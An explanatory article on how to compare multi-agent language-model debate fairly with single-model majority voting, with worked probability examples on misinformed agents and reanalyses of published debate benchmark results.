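# Equal-compute single-model baselines for claims that groups of language models resist errors

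## Debate, voting and what a fair comparison holds equal

In multi-agent debate, several copies of a large language model, usually called agents, answer the same question, read one another's answers and then revise their own. The method was first meant to make models reason better and invent fewer facts. It has since also gained a reputation for robustness, because a group of agents is thought to catch errors that a single model would miss and to withstand a member that has picked up bad information.

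Evidence for robustness often comes from experiments in which one of three agents reads a false passage about a question and the three then discuss it. The group usually answers correctly, while a model working alone with the same passage usually does not. Discussion may not explain the difference, because the group also produced more answers and two of its three members never saw the passage. The comparison leaves open how well the same three agents would have done by voting without discussion.

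### Several answers from one model

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every possible next token, and the software converts the scores into probabilities and uses them to draw a token at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Real Python, a programming reference site, explains that the software divides the scores by the temperature before converting them, so a high temperature evens out the probabilities and a low one concentrates them on the highest-scoring tokens. At any temperature above zero, the same question can lead to different chains of reasoning and different answers. Even temperature zero does not quite guarantee identical output. Some vendors no longer let users adjust the setting (Anthropic's interface rejects any value but 1.0 for models released after Claude Opus 4.6), but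 repeated draws at 1.0 still vary.

Self-consistency uses this variety by sampling many responses from one model and keeping the most common final answer, regardless of the reasoning behind it. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) prompted a model to reason step by step and sampled complete responses at a temperature of 0.5 or 0.7. With 40 samples per question, the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, rose from 56.5% to 74.4%. The 56.5% baseline used a single response, generated by taking the most likely token at every step. Weighting each answer by the probability the model assigned to it gave 74.1%, so a plain count works about as well. The method needs answers that a program can match and count, such as numbers or lettered options. Essays would also need a rule for deciding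 when two of them agree.

That is a gain of about 18 points from a single model, without any discussion between models. Any claim that discussion helps has to use this result as its baseline.

### The debate protocol, counted in calls

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) sets out the protocol that most later work follows. Each agent first answers the question independently. The software then adds the other agents' answers to each agent's prompt and instructs it to use them as additional advice and give an updated response. The experimenter chooses how many rounds to repeat this step, and a majority vote over the last answers usually determines the final answer.

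In their illustration, two agents count the gems in a treasure chest. The chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. The first agent starts with 225 and the second with 595, which is correct. After reading the second agent's solution, the first corrects its count of rubies but still gets the emeralds wrong, and answers 560. After one more exchange, both answer 595. Each agent has answered three times, so the debate takes six calls to the model. With three agents and three rounds, it takes nine.

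Papers differ on whether the agents' independent first answers count as a round of debate. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) counts them, so its three agents make nine calls over three rounds. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) counts only the exchanges that follow the first answers, so it describes a nine-call debate as having two rounds. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) numbers the independent answers as round 0 and adds three rounds, for a total of twelve calls. To avoid the ambiguity, the number of calls can be written as N × (T + 1), where N agents answer independently and then exchange answers T times.

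The number of calls is only a rough measure of compute, because a debating agent has more to read. Suppose the question is Q tokens long and every response is A tokens long. Nine independent samples use 9Q + 9A tokens, counting input and output. A debate of three agents over three rounds also takes nine calls. The first three are the same as independent samples, but each of the other six also has three earlier responses in its input (the agent's own and its two peers'), which brings the total to 9Q + 27A. Both procedures generate 9A tokens, but when responses are much longer than questions, the debate processes about three times as many tokens in total. Ferreira and colleagues measured ratios of 3.4 for total tokens and 1.06 for generated tokens.

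### Three votes, some of them misled

A small calculation shows how much voting alone can reduce errors. Suppose a question has two possible answers. An uninformed sample, drawn without any extra input, is right with probability 0.8. A misinformed sample, drawn after the model has read a misleading passage, is right with probability 0.3. Three samples vote, each generated without access to the others' answers. Assume for now that, given which samples get the passage, each is right or wrong independently of the others.

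If no sample is misinformed, the majority is right when all three votes are right (0.8³ = 0.512) or exactly two are (3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384). The majority is therefore right with probability 0.896.

If one of the three samples is given the passage, the majority is right with probability 0.736. The two samples without the passage are both right with probability 0.64, which is enough for a correct majority. They split with probability 0.32, and the third vote then decides the result. That vote is right with probability 0.3, which adds 0.096. If both are wrong, so is the majority, whatever the third vote is.

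With two misinformed samples, the one uninformed vote is right with probability 0.8. The majority is then right if at least one misinformed vote is also right, which has probability 1 − 0.7² = 0.51, so this case contributes 0.8 × 0.51 = 0.408. If the uninformed vote is wrong (probability 0.2), both misinformed votes must be right (0.3² = 0.09), which adds 0.2 × 0.09 = 0.018. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.426. With all three samples misinformed, that probability is 0.3³ + 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 = 0.027 + 0.189 = 0.216.

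The second of these results explains the puzzle. A lone misinformed model is right 30% of the time, while a group with one misinformed member is right almost 74% of the time. The models never communicated, even though the difference looks like resistance to misinformation. The misinformed vote matters only when the two uninformed votes disagree, which happens in about a third of cases. This protection is called dilution because unexposed votes outnumber exposed ones, and it doesn't require any agent to notice that the passage is false.

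The passage also harms the group. Without it, the group would have been right 89.6% of the time, so one misled vote in three lowers its accuracy by 16 points, to below that of a single model that never saw the passage.

The benefit of dilution is also limited. The table compares the three-vote results with the average accuracy of the individual samples, and repeats the calculation for nine votes with the same proportions of misinformed samples.

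| Share of votes misinformed | Average single sample | Majority of three | Majority of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.800 | 0.896 | 0.980 |
| One third | 0.633 | 0.736 | 0.835 |
| Two thirds | 0.467 | 0.426 | 0.402 |
| All | 0.300 | 0.216 | 0.099 |

In the top two rows, voting is more accurate than the average sample, and nine votes are more accurate than three. In the bottom two rows, where most votes are misinformed, voting is less accurate than the average sample, and adding votes lowers accuracy further. When all nine votes are misinformed, the majority is right one time in ten.

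The Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785 the theorem behind the upper half of the table. The modern version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) applies to independent voters who all have the same probability, above one half, of being right. The chance that their majority is right rises with the size of the group (taking odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty. If the probability is below one half, the chance that the majority is wrong rises and approaches certainty instead.

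### What to hold equal

The example suggests three things that a comparison between a group and a single model has to match: compute, exposure and information.

A compute-matched baseline gives a single model as much compute as the group uses, and the comparison has to specify whether that is measured in calls, generated tokens or total tokens. Huang and colleagues called for baselines with comparable inference compute in 2023, and some recent work includes them. *Remember and Reweight* (2026), which proposes a new form of debate, gives self-consistency nine samples because its debates use three agents over three rounds. The number of samples affects the comparison, since the accuracy of self-consistency rose with every increase in samples on all three models in that study. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) includes a vote of five and a larger single judge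 on the principle that a procedure with several roles should be compared with the same amount of compute used without roles.

Exposure is the number or share of agents, or of samples, that receive the misleading input. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) built an exposure-matched baseline for debates among three agents. Three independent samples vote, and the number of samples that receive a false passage equals the number of agents that receive it in the debate. The baseline doesn't match compute, since the debates used 10,000 to 50,000 tokens per question and the votes used 900 to 4,800. This imbalance favours debate, so a tie counts against debate, and a win could be partly due to the larger budget.

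Matching both the number of calls and the share that are misinformed is simple in principle. A debate of nine calls in which one of three agents is misinformed corresponds to nine independent samples, three of them misinformed. The other two agents in the debate also read what the misinformed agent wrote, but the baseline should leave out that contact because it is part of the effect of discussion.

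Information covers whatever else is available to the agents. In the most obvious case, each agent gets a different document. A single model that gets only one of the documents will do worse than the group because it has less evidence, regardless of how good the discussion is, so a fair comparison gives the single model all of them.

A fair comparison must also hold instructions equal, because they are information. Huang and colleagues give an example from self-correction, in which one model revises its own work. The task was to write a text that used all of 20 to 30 given concepts. In the original study, the first prompt did not make clear that every concept had to appear, but the feedback step asked the model to find the missing ones. Revision raised coverage of the concepts from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirement into the first prompt, the model covered 81.8%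 at the first attempt, and revision lowered this to 75.1%.

Debates carry the same risk because they usually have their own system prompt. Becker and colleagues found that giving their debate prompt to a single agent lowered Llama-3.3's accuracy on one set of factual questions from 0.64 to 0.53. Anyone who compared the debate with a single agent lacking that prompt would have wrongly attributed this loss to the discussion.

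### Splitting a group's result into parts

With matched baselines in hand, it becomes possible to say where a group's accuracy comes from. Write S for the accuracy of a single uninformed sample, V(k) for an independent vote of three samples with k of them misinformed, and D(k) for a debate among three agents with k misinformed. Becker and colleagues go from one uninformed sample to a fully misinformed debate in three steps:

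D(3) − S = [V(0) − S] + [D(0) − V(0)] + [D(3) − D(0)]

The first bracket is ensembling, the gain from having several answers to count. The second is interaction, which is what discussion adds or removes when nobody is misled. The third is the cost of misinformation. (In their experiments the first two moved accuracy by at most 0.04 each, while the third was a loss of 0.14 to 0.47.)

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) clearly separates the effect of ensembling from that of interaction by defining a majority vote as a debate with zero rounds (T = 0). The vote counts the same answers that the debate starts from, so any later change in accuracy comes from the debate rounds. However, the debate makes more calls than the vote.

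Claims about robustness depend on the interaction effect at the exposure in question, which is D(1) − V(1) when one agent is misled. D(0) − V(0) cannot show this effect, because discussion might do nothing for a group of uninformed agents and still help or hurt them when one has read something false.

Suppose, in the worked example, that a debate with one misinformed agent reaches 0.78. That is 48 points above the lone misinformed model's 0.3, but three independent votes with the same exposure to misinformation already reach 0.736, so discussion adds at most about four of those points. If the debate took nine calls, the equal-compute comparison is nine independent votes with a third of the samples misinformed, which reaches 0.835, five or six points above the debate.

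Both baselines are legitimate. The three-vote comparison suits someone who wants to know whether the exchange improved on the answers the agents already had, and the nine-vote comparison suits someone deciding how to use nine calls. A reflection control separates the effect of the exchange from the effect of thinking again. In this design, agents reconsider their own answers for as many rounds as the debate lasts, without seeing their peers' answers.

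### Where the arithmetic gives out

A model's chance of answering correctly varies from question to question. Suppose a model averages 0.8 on a test because it always answers half the questions correctly and answers the other half correctly 60% of the time. Taking the majority of three votes doesn't change its accuracy on the first half and raises its accuracy on the second to 0.648, so the test average rises to 0.824, well below the 0.896 it would reach if every question had a 0.8 chance. An average above one half can also include many questions that the model gets wrong more often than right, and voting lowers accuracy on those.

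*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) shows such a split. The study used OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B to judge whether pieces of agentic coding work met particular criteria, and ran each judgment nine times. On about 80% of the criteria, a single call was right more often than not, and voting raised accuracy to nearly 100%. On the remaining 20%, accuracy was 10.5% with one vote, 4.4% with five and zero with nine. If the same nine runs were used both to sort the criteria and to vote, as the set-up suggests, accuracy with nine votes had to be zero. The theory predicts the decline from one vote to five.

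Samples from one model also share errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that votes can be statistically dependent even if the voters never met, because they can have common causes, such as the same evidence, concepts or misleading witness. For language models, these causes include the training data, the prompt and, for samples exposed to it, the passage itself. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of competition mathematics, calculates that eight attempts with an average error correlation of 0.3 are worth about 2.6 independent ones. Batra and colleagues found that discussion adds further dependence.

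These two limits are closely related. Separate draws from one model on one fixed prompt are independent, like repeated tosses of one coin. The correlation appears across a whole test, because when one sample gets a question wrong, the next tends to get it wrong too. The Encyclopedia describes the resulting problem for jury theorems in general. Making votes independent requires holding fixed everything the voters share, and then in some cases, such as those with misleading evidence, each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. The misinformed samples in the example, at 0.3, are one such case.

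Shared errors can make a group look either worse or better than the calculation suggests. In the extreme case, an uninformed sample is always right on four fifths of the questions and always wrong on the rest. Voting among uninformed samples then leaves accuracy at 0.8. But in a group with one misled member, the two uninformed votes now always agree, so the misled vote never decides the outcome, and the group is right with probability 0.8 instead of 0.736. The misled vote is fully diluted, and a group of near-identical agents would look immune to one misled member even though it contributes no second opinion. Since the direction of the error depends on the model and the questions, a calculated figure like 0.736 cannot replace a measured baseline. The experimenter has to run the independent vote on the same questions and with the same passages as the debate.

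## The 2023 debate result recounted with equal samples

In a paper posted in May 2023, Du and colleagues reported that debate beat every baseline. Later that year, Huang and colleagues repeated one of the experiments on more questions, giving the single model as many samples as the debate used, and debate lost. Both teams used gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, an early version of ChatGPT, so the accuracies are long out of date.

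### The original claim

Du and colleagues tried debate on six tasks. Three tested reasoning: working out arithmetic expressions, solving GSM8K word problems and choosing the next move in a chess game. The others tested factual accuracy: writing short biographies of computer scientists, answering multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU benchmark and naming a legal chess move. Most debates had three agents and two rounds, counting the independent first answers as a round, so each took six model calls. Most tasks were tested on only 100 questions.

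The table gives the percentage correct on five tasks, as published at the ICML conference in 2024. In the reflection baseline, one model checks its own answer once.

| Task | Single answer | Reflection | Majority vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 67.0 | 72.1 | 75.0 | 81.8 |
| GSM8K | 77.0 | 75.0 | 81.0 | 85.0 |
| MMLU | 63.9 | 57.7 | 67.0 | 71.1 |
| Legal chess moves | 29.3 | 38.8 | 36.0 | 45.2 |
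| Biographies | 66.0 | 68.3 | – | 73.8 |

Debate also did best on the sixth task, where a chess engine scored the suggested moves. The biography task has no voting result because its answers are free text.

The majority vote is the most important baseline here, and its size changed between versions of the paper. In 2023, Huang and colleagues described it as a vote of three, one for each agent. In the 2024 version, it counts six answers to match the six calls of the debate.

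### The recount

Huang and colleagues kept the model, the prompt and the three agents, but ran the debate on all 1,319 questions in the GSM8K test set. They then sampled the same model three, six and nine times and took the majority answer.

| Responses per question | Self-consistency | Debate among three agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.7 | – |
| 3 | 82.5 | – |
| 6 | 85.3 | 83.2 |
| 9 | 88.2 | 83.0 |

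When the number of agents is matched, debate beats the vote of three by 0.7 points after one exchange and by 0.5 after two. When the number of responses is matched, debate trails the vote by 2.1 points at six responses and by 5.2 at nine.

The result reverses because the two procedures use extra calls differently. Each new call in self-consistency adds a vote, while a debate among three agents always ends with three votes and uses its later calls to replace earlier answers. Debate therefore does better only if revising answers improves accuracy more than adding votes would. In this experiment, three more samples raised the accuracy of voting by 2.8 points, and another three raised it by 2.9. The first exchange between agents added about 0.7 points, and the second added nothing.

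With 1,319 questions, each of these accuracies has a standard error of about one point. The 0.7-point lead and the 2.1-point deficit are each weak evidence on their own, but the 5.2-point deficit is hard to attribute to chance. The comparison also favoured debate, because it equalised the number of calls rather than total tokens.

### Choosing an answer or correcting one

Huang and colleagues concluded from this that debate is a way to reach consistency across several responses, and that calling it critique or self-correction is misleading. In self-consistency a program counts the answers, while in debate the models read them and settle on one. They argued that the gain in both cases comes from having several responses to choose from.

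"Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet" also reports results that cast doubt on whether models were finding mistakes. When GPT-3.5 reviewed its own GSM8K answers twice without outside help, its accuracy fell from 75.9% to 74.7%. On CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, it fell from 75.8% to 41.8%. Earlier studies had reported gains from self-correction, but their experimenters used the correct answer to decide when to stop revising, so the model could not change an answer that was already right.

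Some of the original evidence fits this account badly. Du and colleagues describe debates in which every agent starts out wrong and the group still ends up right, which choosing among the first answers cannot explain. They say there were many such cases but give no rate, and an agent that retries an arithmetic problem will sometimes get it right by luck. They also found that showing agents their peers' reasoning as well as their final answers raised accuracy from 81.6% to 85.0% on GSM8K and from 63.0% to 71.1% on MMLU. If agents were only counting answers, the reasoning should have made no difference. A vote among agents that had each rechecked their own work reached 65.0% on MMLU, six points below debate.

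Each result comes from 100 questions, so none is decisive. The recount also doesn't fully support the conclusion drawn from it. Debate was no more accurate than counting votes on GSM8K, but the agents might have corrected some answers and spoiled about as many others.

### Six votes in two laboratories

The 2024 version of the original paper gives debate and voting the same number of calls, and debate still scores higher. Du and colleagues repeated the GSM8K comparison on three sets of 100 questions. Debate scored 85, 81 and 84, averaging 83.3, and the vote scored 81, 76 and 76, averaging 77.7.

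The debate average is almost identical to the 83.2% in the recount, but the voting results differ. Six votes reached 77.7% in this study and 85.3% in the recount, a gap too wide for the choice of questions to explain easily. Different sampling settings could explain it, as could different rules for extracting the final number from a response. The recount is probably the better guide, since it used over four times as many questions, but a gap this large means that a weak implementation of the vote can make debate look good.

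Du and colleagues also compared a two-round debate among ten agents with a vote over fifty samples. Debate led by four points on each of three tasks, scoring 96% to 92% on arithmetic, 89% to 85% on GSM8K and 71% to 67% on MMLU. This is the paper's best evidence for debate, because debate led with only 20 calls against the vote's 50. However, each lead is just four questions in a hundred, and the debate may well have used more tokens overall because each agent read the full responses of nine peers.

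### Debates with tuned settings

GSM8K is one task, and debate might do better on others. *Should we be going MAD?* (Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2023) compares debate methods with other ways of prompting GPT-3.5 on seven datasets, three of them medical. No method was best on all seven. When each method used its best settings, the original debate protocol beat self-consistency on two datasets, lost on three and tied on two. Debate scored 64% and self-consistency 60% on MedQA, a set of questions from the US medical licensing exam. On the medical part of MMLU, debate scored 73% and self-consistency 78%.

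Picking the best settings after seeing the results favours methods with many settings to try, so Smit and colleagues also chose each method's settings on some datasets and tested them on another of the same kind. On the medical questions, the top two methods were self-consistency and Medprompt, a voting method that adds worked examples and varies how the question is presented. On the non-medical questions, a single agent beat every method except self-consistency and a form of debate called Multi-Persona.

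Smit and colleagues' main argument in debate's favour was Multi-Persona, a method in which an "angel" agent proposes an answer, a "devil" agent opposes it, and a judge decides between them. They added an instruction that the devil should agree with the other agents a given percentage of the time. On 376 medical licensing questions, a high percentage improved Multi-Persona's accuracy by about 15%. A similar instruction improved the original protocol by about 5% and did almost nothing for ChatEval, whose agents take roles such as critic and scientist. Setting agreement at 90% moved Multi-Persona from the worst method on MedQA to the best, ahead of self-consistency. They concluded that debate is harder to tune than other methods but not necessarily worse.

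That is a fair reading of the numbers, but a devil that agrees nine times in ten does little debating. The original devil disagreed even when the angel was right, and the method's final answers were on average less accurate than the first agent's opening answer, so much of the gain may have come from undoing this damage. The agreement level was also picked on a subset of MedQA before being tested on the full set. It carried over to GPT-4 but worked poorly on Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight model. On a set of 50 arithmetic puzzles with tempting wrong answers, disagreement helped instead. Choosing the right agreement level therefore requires knowing in advance what kind of question will be asked.

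### What counted as a win in 36 settings

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, ran a much larger test. They tested five debate methods with four models on nine benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics and programming, or 36 settings per method. The methods were the original protocol, Multi-Persona, ChatEval, Exchange-of-Thought (whose agents also see a confidence score for each answer) and AgentVerse (which recruits a panel of experts for each question). Debates had a budget of about six calls. The main baseline was a single call that told the model to think step by step.

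No debate method won in more than 20% of the settings. Four of them won in roughly 15%, and Multi-Persona never did.

Zhang and colleagues ran each method three times and compared methods using an analysis of variance, which tests the difference between two averages against the variation between repeated runs. They recorded a tie if a difference that large would arise by chance more than 5% of the time. Otherwise, the method with the higher average won. With GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, the original protocol averaged 94.9% on GSM8K and the single call 93.6%. The runs varied enough that a test on those two results gives a tie. Three runs are too few to detect most small advantages, so a low win rate can reflect many ties and does not mean that debate usually lost.

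The comparison also broke the rule that instructions should be equal, because the single model was told to think step by step but the agents in the original protocol and in ChatEval were not. On MMLU, this instruction alone raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 65.3% to 80.7%. Agents without it reached 74.7% by debating, which counts as a loss to the single call even though they improved by nine points.

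In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues added the step-by-step instruction to the original debate protocol. It then reached 84.1% on MMLU, and its average was higher than the single call's on eight of the nine benchmarks. Self-consistency, which already had the instruction, is a harder baseline to beat. Debate scored higher than self-consistency on two of the seven benchmarks where a program can count votes and lower on five, and the differences average less than a tenth of a point. On this model, giving debate the same instruction turns its apparent defeat into a tie with voting, a result that Choi and colleagues later tried to explain mathematically.

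Some of the other wins and losses also had little to do with discussion. With the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, AgentVerse solved only 5.5% of GSM8K problems, while a single direct call solved 70.4%. ICLR Blogposts' *Multi-LLM-Agents Debate*, which covers the same evaluation, attributes AgentVerse's poor results with this model to its strict formatting rules, because the debate fails when an agent's response breaks them. AgentVerse did well on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, because its agents could run their code and see the results, while the single model could not.

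The same study has some evidence on whether agents correct mistakes. Zhang and colleagues counted how often each method fixed an answer that a direct call had got wrong, and how often it spoiled one that had been right. Multi-Persona, ChatEval and AgentVerse fixed many answers but also spoiled many, while the original protocol and Exchange-of-Thought did less of either.

### Teams of different models

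Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so another defence of debate is that it should use different models. Du and colleagues tried this on 20 GSM8K problems. On its own, Google's Bard solved 11 and ChatGPT solved 14. When they debated, they solved 17.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea more widely. For each agent response, their software picked GPT-4o-mini or Llama 3.1 70B at random. The table shows the average accuracy over the nine benchmarks.

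| Debate method | GPT-4o-mini only | Llama 3.1 70B only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original protocol | 74.3 | 69.9 | 76.7 |
| Exchange-of-Thought | 73.4 | 66.5 | 75.7 |
| ChatEval | 74.8 | 69.6 | 75.1 |
| AgentVerse | 75.7 | 68.4 | 74.0 |

They described this as a consistent improvement, since every mixed team beat the average of the two single-model teams. That is a weak standard, because anyone who has both models can use the better one. The mixed teams scored 2.4, 2.3 and 0.3 points higher than the GPT-4o-mini teams with the first three methods, and 1.7 points lower with AgentVerse. *PACE* (2026), a reanalysis of debate experiments, raises the same objection and notes that the comparison has no self-consistency baseline. A single step-by-step call to GPT-4o-mini averaged 77.0 on these benchmarks, slightly more than the best mixed team.

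The evidence for mixing models is stronger when the agents also get the step-by-step instruction. The mixed team using the original protocol then beat GPT-4o-mini's self-consistency on six of seven benchmarks, by 1.7 points on average over the seven. On MMLU it scored 87.3% against 82.1%. This is the clearest win for debate in the study, but the discussion may not be the cause. Zhang and colleagues traced much of the benefit of mixing to questions that only one of the two models could solve, and a vote over answers from both models could use the same difference without any discussion. They did not run that vote. Ferreira and colleagues made this kind of comparison in 2026 and found that voting did better than discussion wherever a team combined strong and weak models.

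A team's accuracy also depends on which models are in it. In tests reported in ICLR Blogposts, two Llama agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent scored 88.2% on MMLU, while three Llama agents scored 84.2%. Replacing the GPT-4o-mini agent with one based on Anthropic's Claude Haiku lowered the score to 70.0%.

Other defenders of debate have changed its rules. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, argue that agents told to win will mislead one another, and that agents told to reach consensus agree too early. Their collaborative format outperformed earlier forms of debate at tasks such as finding errors. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) reports that the original protocol beats both direct and step-by-step prompting on most datasets, while some other debate methods do worse than them. But these comparisons are with other debates or a single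 response, so they do not answer the 2023 objection, which was about a vote with the same number of samples.

### Honest mistakes and misled agents

None of these studies gave an agent misleading input, such as a false passage, so the mistakes were the models' own. The studies therefore bear on D(0) − V(0) but do not measure D(1) − V(1), the effect of discussion when one agent is misled.

The devil in Multi-Persona is the closest these experiments come to a faulty member. The instruction to agree 90% of the time worked on medical questions, where the other agent was usually right, but it would be dangerous if the other agent had read a false passage.

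## Debate against voting on seven benchmarks, and the proof offered for the tie

Debate and voting often score about the same when they get the same instructions. Choi and colleagues compared the two on seven benchmarks and offered a mathematical explanation for the similar scores, which many later papers on debate take as their starting point.

### Five agents, with and without discussion

Each debate used five copies of one small open-weight model, either Qwen2.5-7B or Llama 3.1 8B. In decentralised debate, the original protocol, every agent reads all the others' latest answers. In sparse debate, each agent reads only some of the others' answers. In centralised debate, one agent combines all the answers in each round. The debates ran for two, three or five exchanges. The vote counted the five answers the agents gave independently, before any exchange.

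The table gives the percentage correct for Qwen with decentralised debate. Professional medicine and formal logic are parts of MMLU.

| Benchmark | Questions | Single agent | Vote of five | Debate, two exchanges | Debate, five exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 100 | 81.4 | 99.0 | 76.0 | 67.0 |
| GSM8K | 300 | 87.1 | 94.0 | 88.7 | 83.3 |
| Professional medicine | 272 | 78.7 | 79.4 | 80.5 | 80.5 |
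| Formal logic | 126 | 49.1 | 54.0 | 55.6 | 47.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 300 | 81.5 | 83.0 | 85.7 | 84.3 |
| Average of all seven | | 72.0 | 76.9 | 73.8 | 70.5 |

The average also covers HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a text, and HH-RLHF, where it picks which of two examples is more helpful or less harmful. With Llama, a single agent averaged 62.0%, the vote 72.4%, and debate 69.3% after two exchanges and 67.6% after five. Centralised debate did worst, averaging below a single agent with both models.

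Most of the vote's lead comes from the two mathematical tasks, where debate clearly lost. On the other five benchmarks, the two methods roughly tied. Debate after two exchanges beat the vote by 1.3 points on average with Qwen and trailed it by 1.4 with Llama. Those differences are small, since a score near 80% on 300 questions has a standard error of about 2.3 points.

Debate also used more compute, with 15 calls per question for two exchanges and 30 for five, while the vote took only five calls. A compute-matched baseline would have given voting at least three times as many samples, so the comparison favours debate.

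The scores for debate and voting were closer with larger models. On four of the benchmarks, debate among three GPT-4 agents scored between 1.5 points below their vote and 0.7 points above it. Giving the Qwen agents different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, put debate ahead of voting on professional medicine, 84.2% to 82.4%, a difference of five questions out of 272.

The ranking can also depend on how a program extracts the answers. When Choi and colleagues told every agent to end with its answer in a fixed format, voting scored 94.0% on GSM8K and debate scored 88.7%. With the extraction rules from the original debate study, the same model scored 67.0% by voting and 75.3% by debate. Faulty parsing can mark correct answers as wrong, and here it reversed the ranking. This may partly explain the gap between the two earlier six-vote results on GSM8K.

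### An agent as a set of counts

The theory deals with one question at a time and assumes a fixed list of K possible answers. Each agent has a positive number for every answer, like a tally of votes it has already seen. If there are two possible answers, an agent with a tally of 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one has a belief of 3/5 in the right answer.

An agent produces an answer in two random steps. It first draws a probability for each answer from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to one. The tallies determine the average and spread of these probabilities. Tallies of 3 and 2 give probabilities that average 0.6 and 0.4 but vary widely, while tallies of 300 and 200 give the same averages with little variation. The agent then draws its answer using the probabilities it drew in the first step. Over both steps, the chance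 of the right answer equals the belief, 0.6.

After an exchange, each agent adds one to an answer's tally for every agent that gave that answer, including itself. This is the usual Bayesian update for a Dirichlet distribution. The update uses only the final answers, so an answer backed by a careful proof counts the same as a guess.

### The voting theorem

Let Δ be the gap between the average probability of the right answer and that of the most likely wrong one. If N agents vote independently and N is greater than K/Δ², then

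P(the vote is right) ≥ 1 − exp[−N(Δ/√K − 1/√N)²]

A large enough group is therefore almost certain to be right, even when the margin is small. With four options and a margin of 0.2, the formula guarantees 63% accuracy for 400 voters and more than 99.9% for 1,600. This resembles Condorcet's theorem, except that the right answer only has to be the most likely one, even if its probability is below one half.

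The formula is of little use for five agents. With four options, its condition requires a margin above 0.89, and even if every agent were certain to be right, it would guarantee only a 1.4% chance that the vote is correct. Choi and colleagues therefore give another bound, 1 − exp[−2N(p − ½)²], for agents that are each right with probability p above one half. For five agents that are each right 80% of the time, it guarantees a 59% chance, while direct calculation gives 94%. Neither bound applies to questions on which a wrong answer is the most likely one.

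### Why the expected belief stays put

A martingale is a quantity that changes at random but whose expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, equals its present value. The usual example is a gambler's money in a fair game, which goes up and down but has an expected change of zero on each bet. Choi and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, an agent's belief in the right answer is a martingale during a debate.

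Suppose three identical agents each start with tallies of 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one. Each gives one answer, then adds all three answers to its own tallies, which now total 8.

| Right answers among the three | Probability | New belief in the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.064 | 3/8 = 0.375 |
| 1 | 0.288 | 4/8 = 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.432 | 5/8 = 0.625 |
| 3 | 0.216 | 6/8 = 0.750 |

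Weighting each new belief by its probability gives an average of 0.6, the same as before the exchange. The exchange helps in about 65% of cases, when at least two agents are right, and hurts in the rest. The gains and losses cancel exactly because the agents draw their answers from the same belief they are updating, so they learn how the random draws turned out but nothing about the question from one another.

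The proof requires that an agent's belief equal the average belief of the agents it reads. Identical agents that all read one another meet this condition, but sparse debate generally does not. In a ring of four agents, where each reads itself and its two neighbours, beliefs start to differ as soon as one agent gives a different answer. An individual agent's belief can then drift, but the group's average still has no expected drift because every agent has the same number of readers.

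### From one agent's belief to the group's vote

The theorem concerns an individual agent's belief, while the benchmark results measure the accuracy of the majority vote. In the example above, the exchange lowers the vote's accuracy from 0.648 to 0.642, even though each agent is still right 60% of the time on average. The first draw now affects all the agents' beliefs, so their errors are more likely to coincide. If the tallies are reversed, so that each agent begins with a belief of 0.4, the exchange raises the vote's accuracy from 0.352 to 0.358.

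The model therefore predicts that debate will do slightly worse than voting on questions the agents usually get right, and slightly better on those they usually get wrong. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as a proof that debate cannot beat majority voting in expectation, but the second example is a small counterexample to that reading.

Choi and colleagues also checked the martingale against their experiments, with mixed results. They reran single rounds of sparse debates on formal logic five times and compared the average accuracy afterwards with the accuracy just before. The two were within about 2.5 points in all six comparisons. They also describe the agents' average accuracy as essentially flat over five rounds of decentralised debate. This is mostly true, but on formal logic Qwen's average fell from 49.4% to 40.5%.

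The largest change comes before that series begins, since the series starts at round 1, which in the paper's notation follows the first exchange. On arithmetic, a single Qwen agent averaged 81.4%, but the five agents averaged 54.0% at round 1. On GSM8K, the figures were 87.1% and 77.4%. A martingale should not fall this sharply at the first step. One possible cause is the limit of 512 tokens per response, since an agent that discusses its peers' solutions at length might run out of tokens before stating its answer. Whatever the cause, discussion substantially lowered accuracy on these two tasks, which a proof of a tie does not explain.

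### When arguments carry weight

The neutral result depends on agents giving right and wrong answers equal weight. Right answers might instead be more persuasive because the reasoning behind them holds up better. If each right answer adds two to the tally and each wrong answer adds one, the expected belief in the three-agent example rises from 0.60 to 0.66 in one exchange. If wrong answers count double instead, it falls to 0.53. Even a modest difference in persuasiveness therefore changes the expected belief more than the neutral model allows, and more rounds would add to the change.

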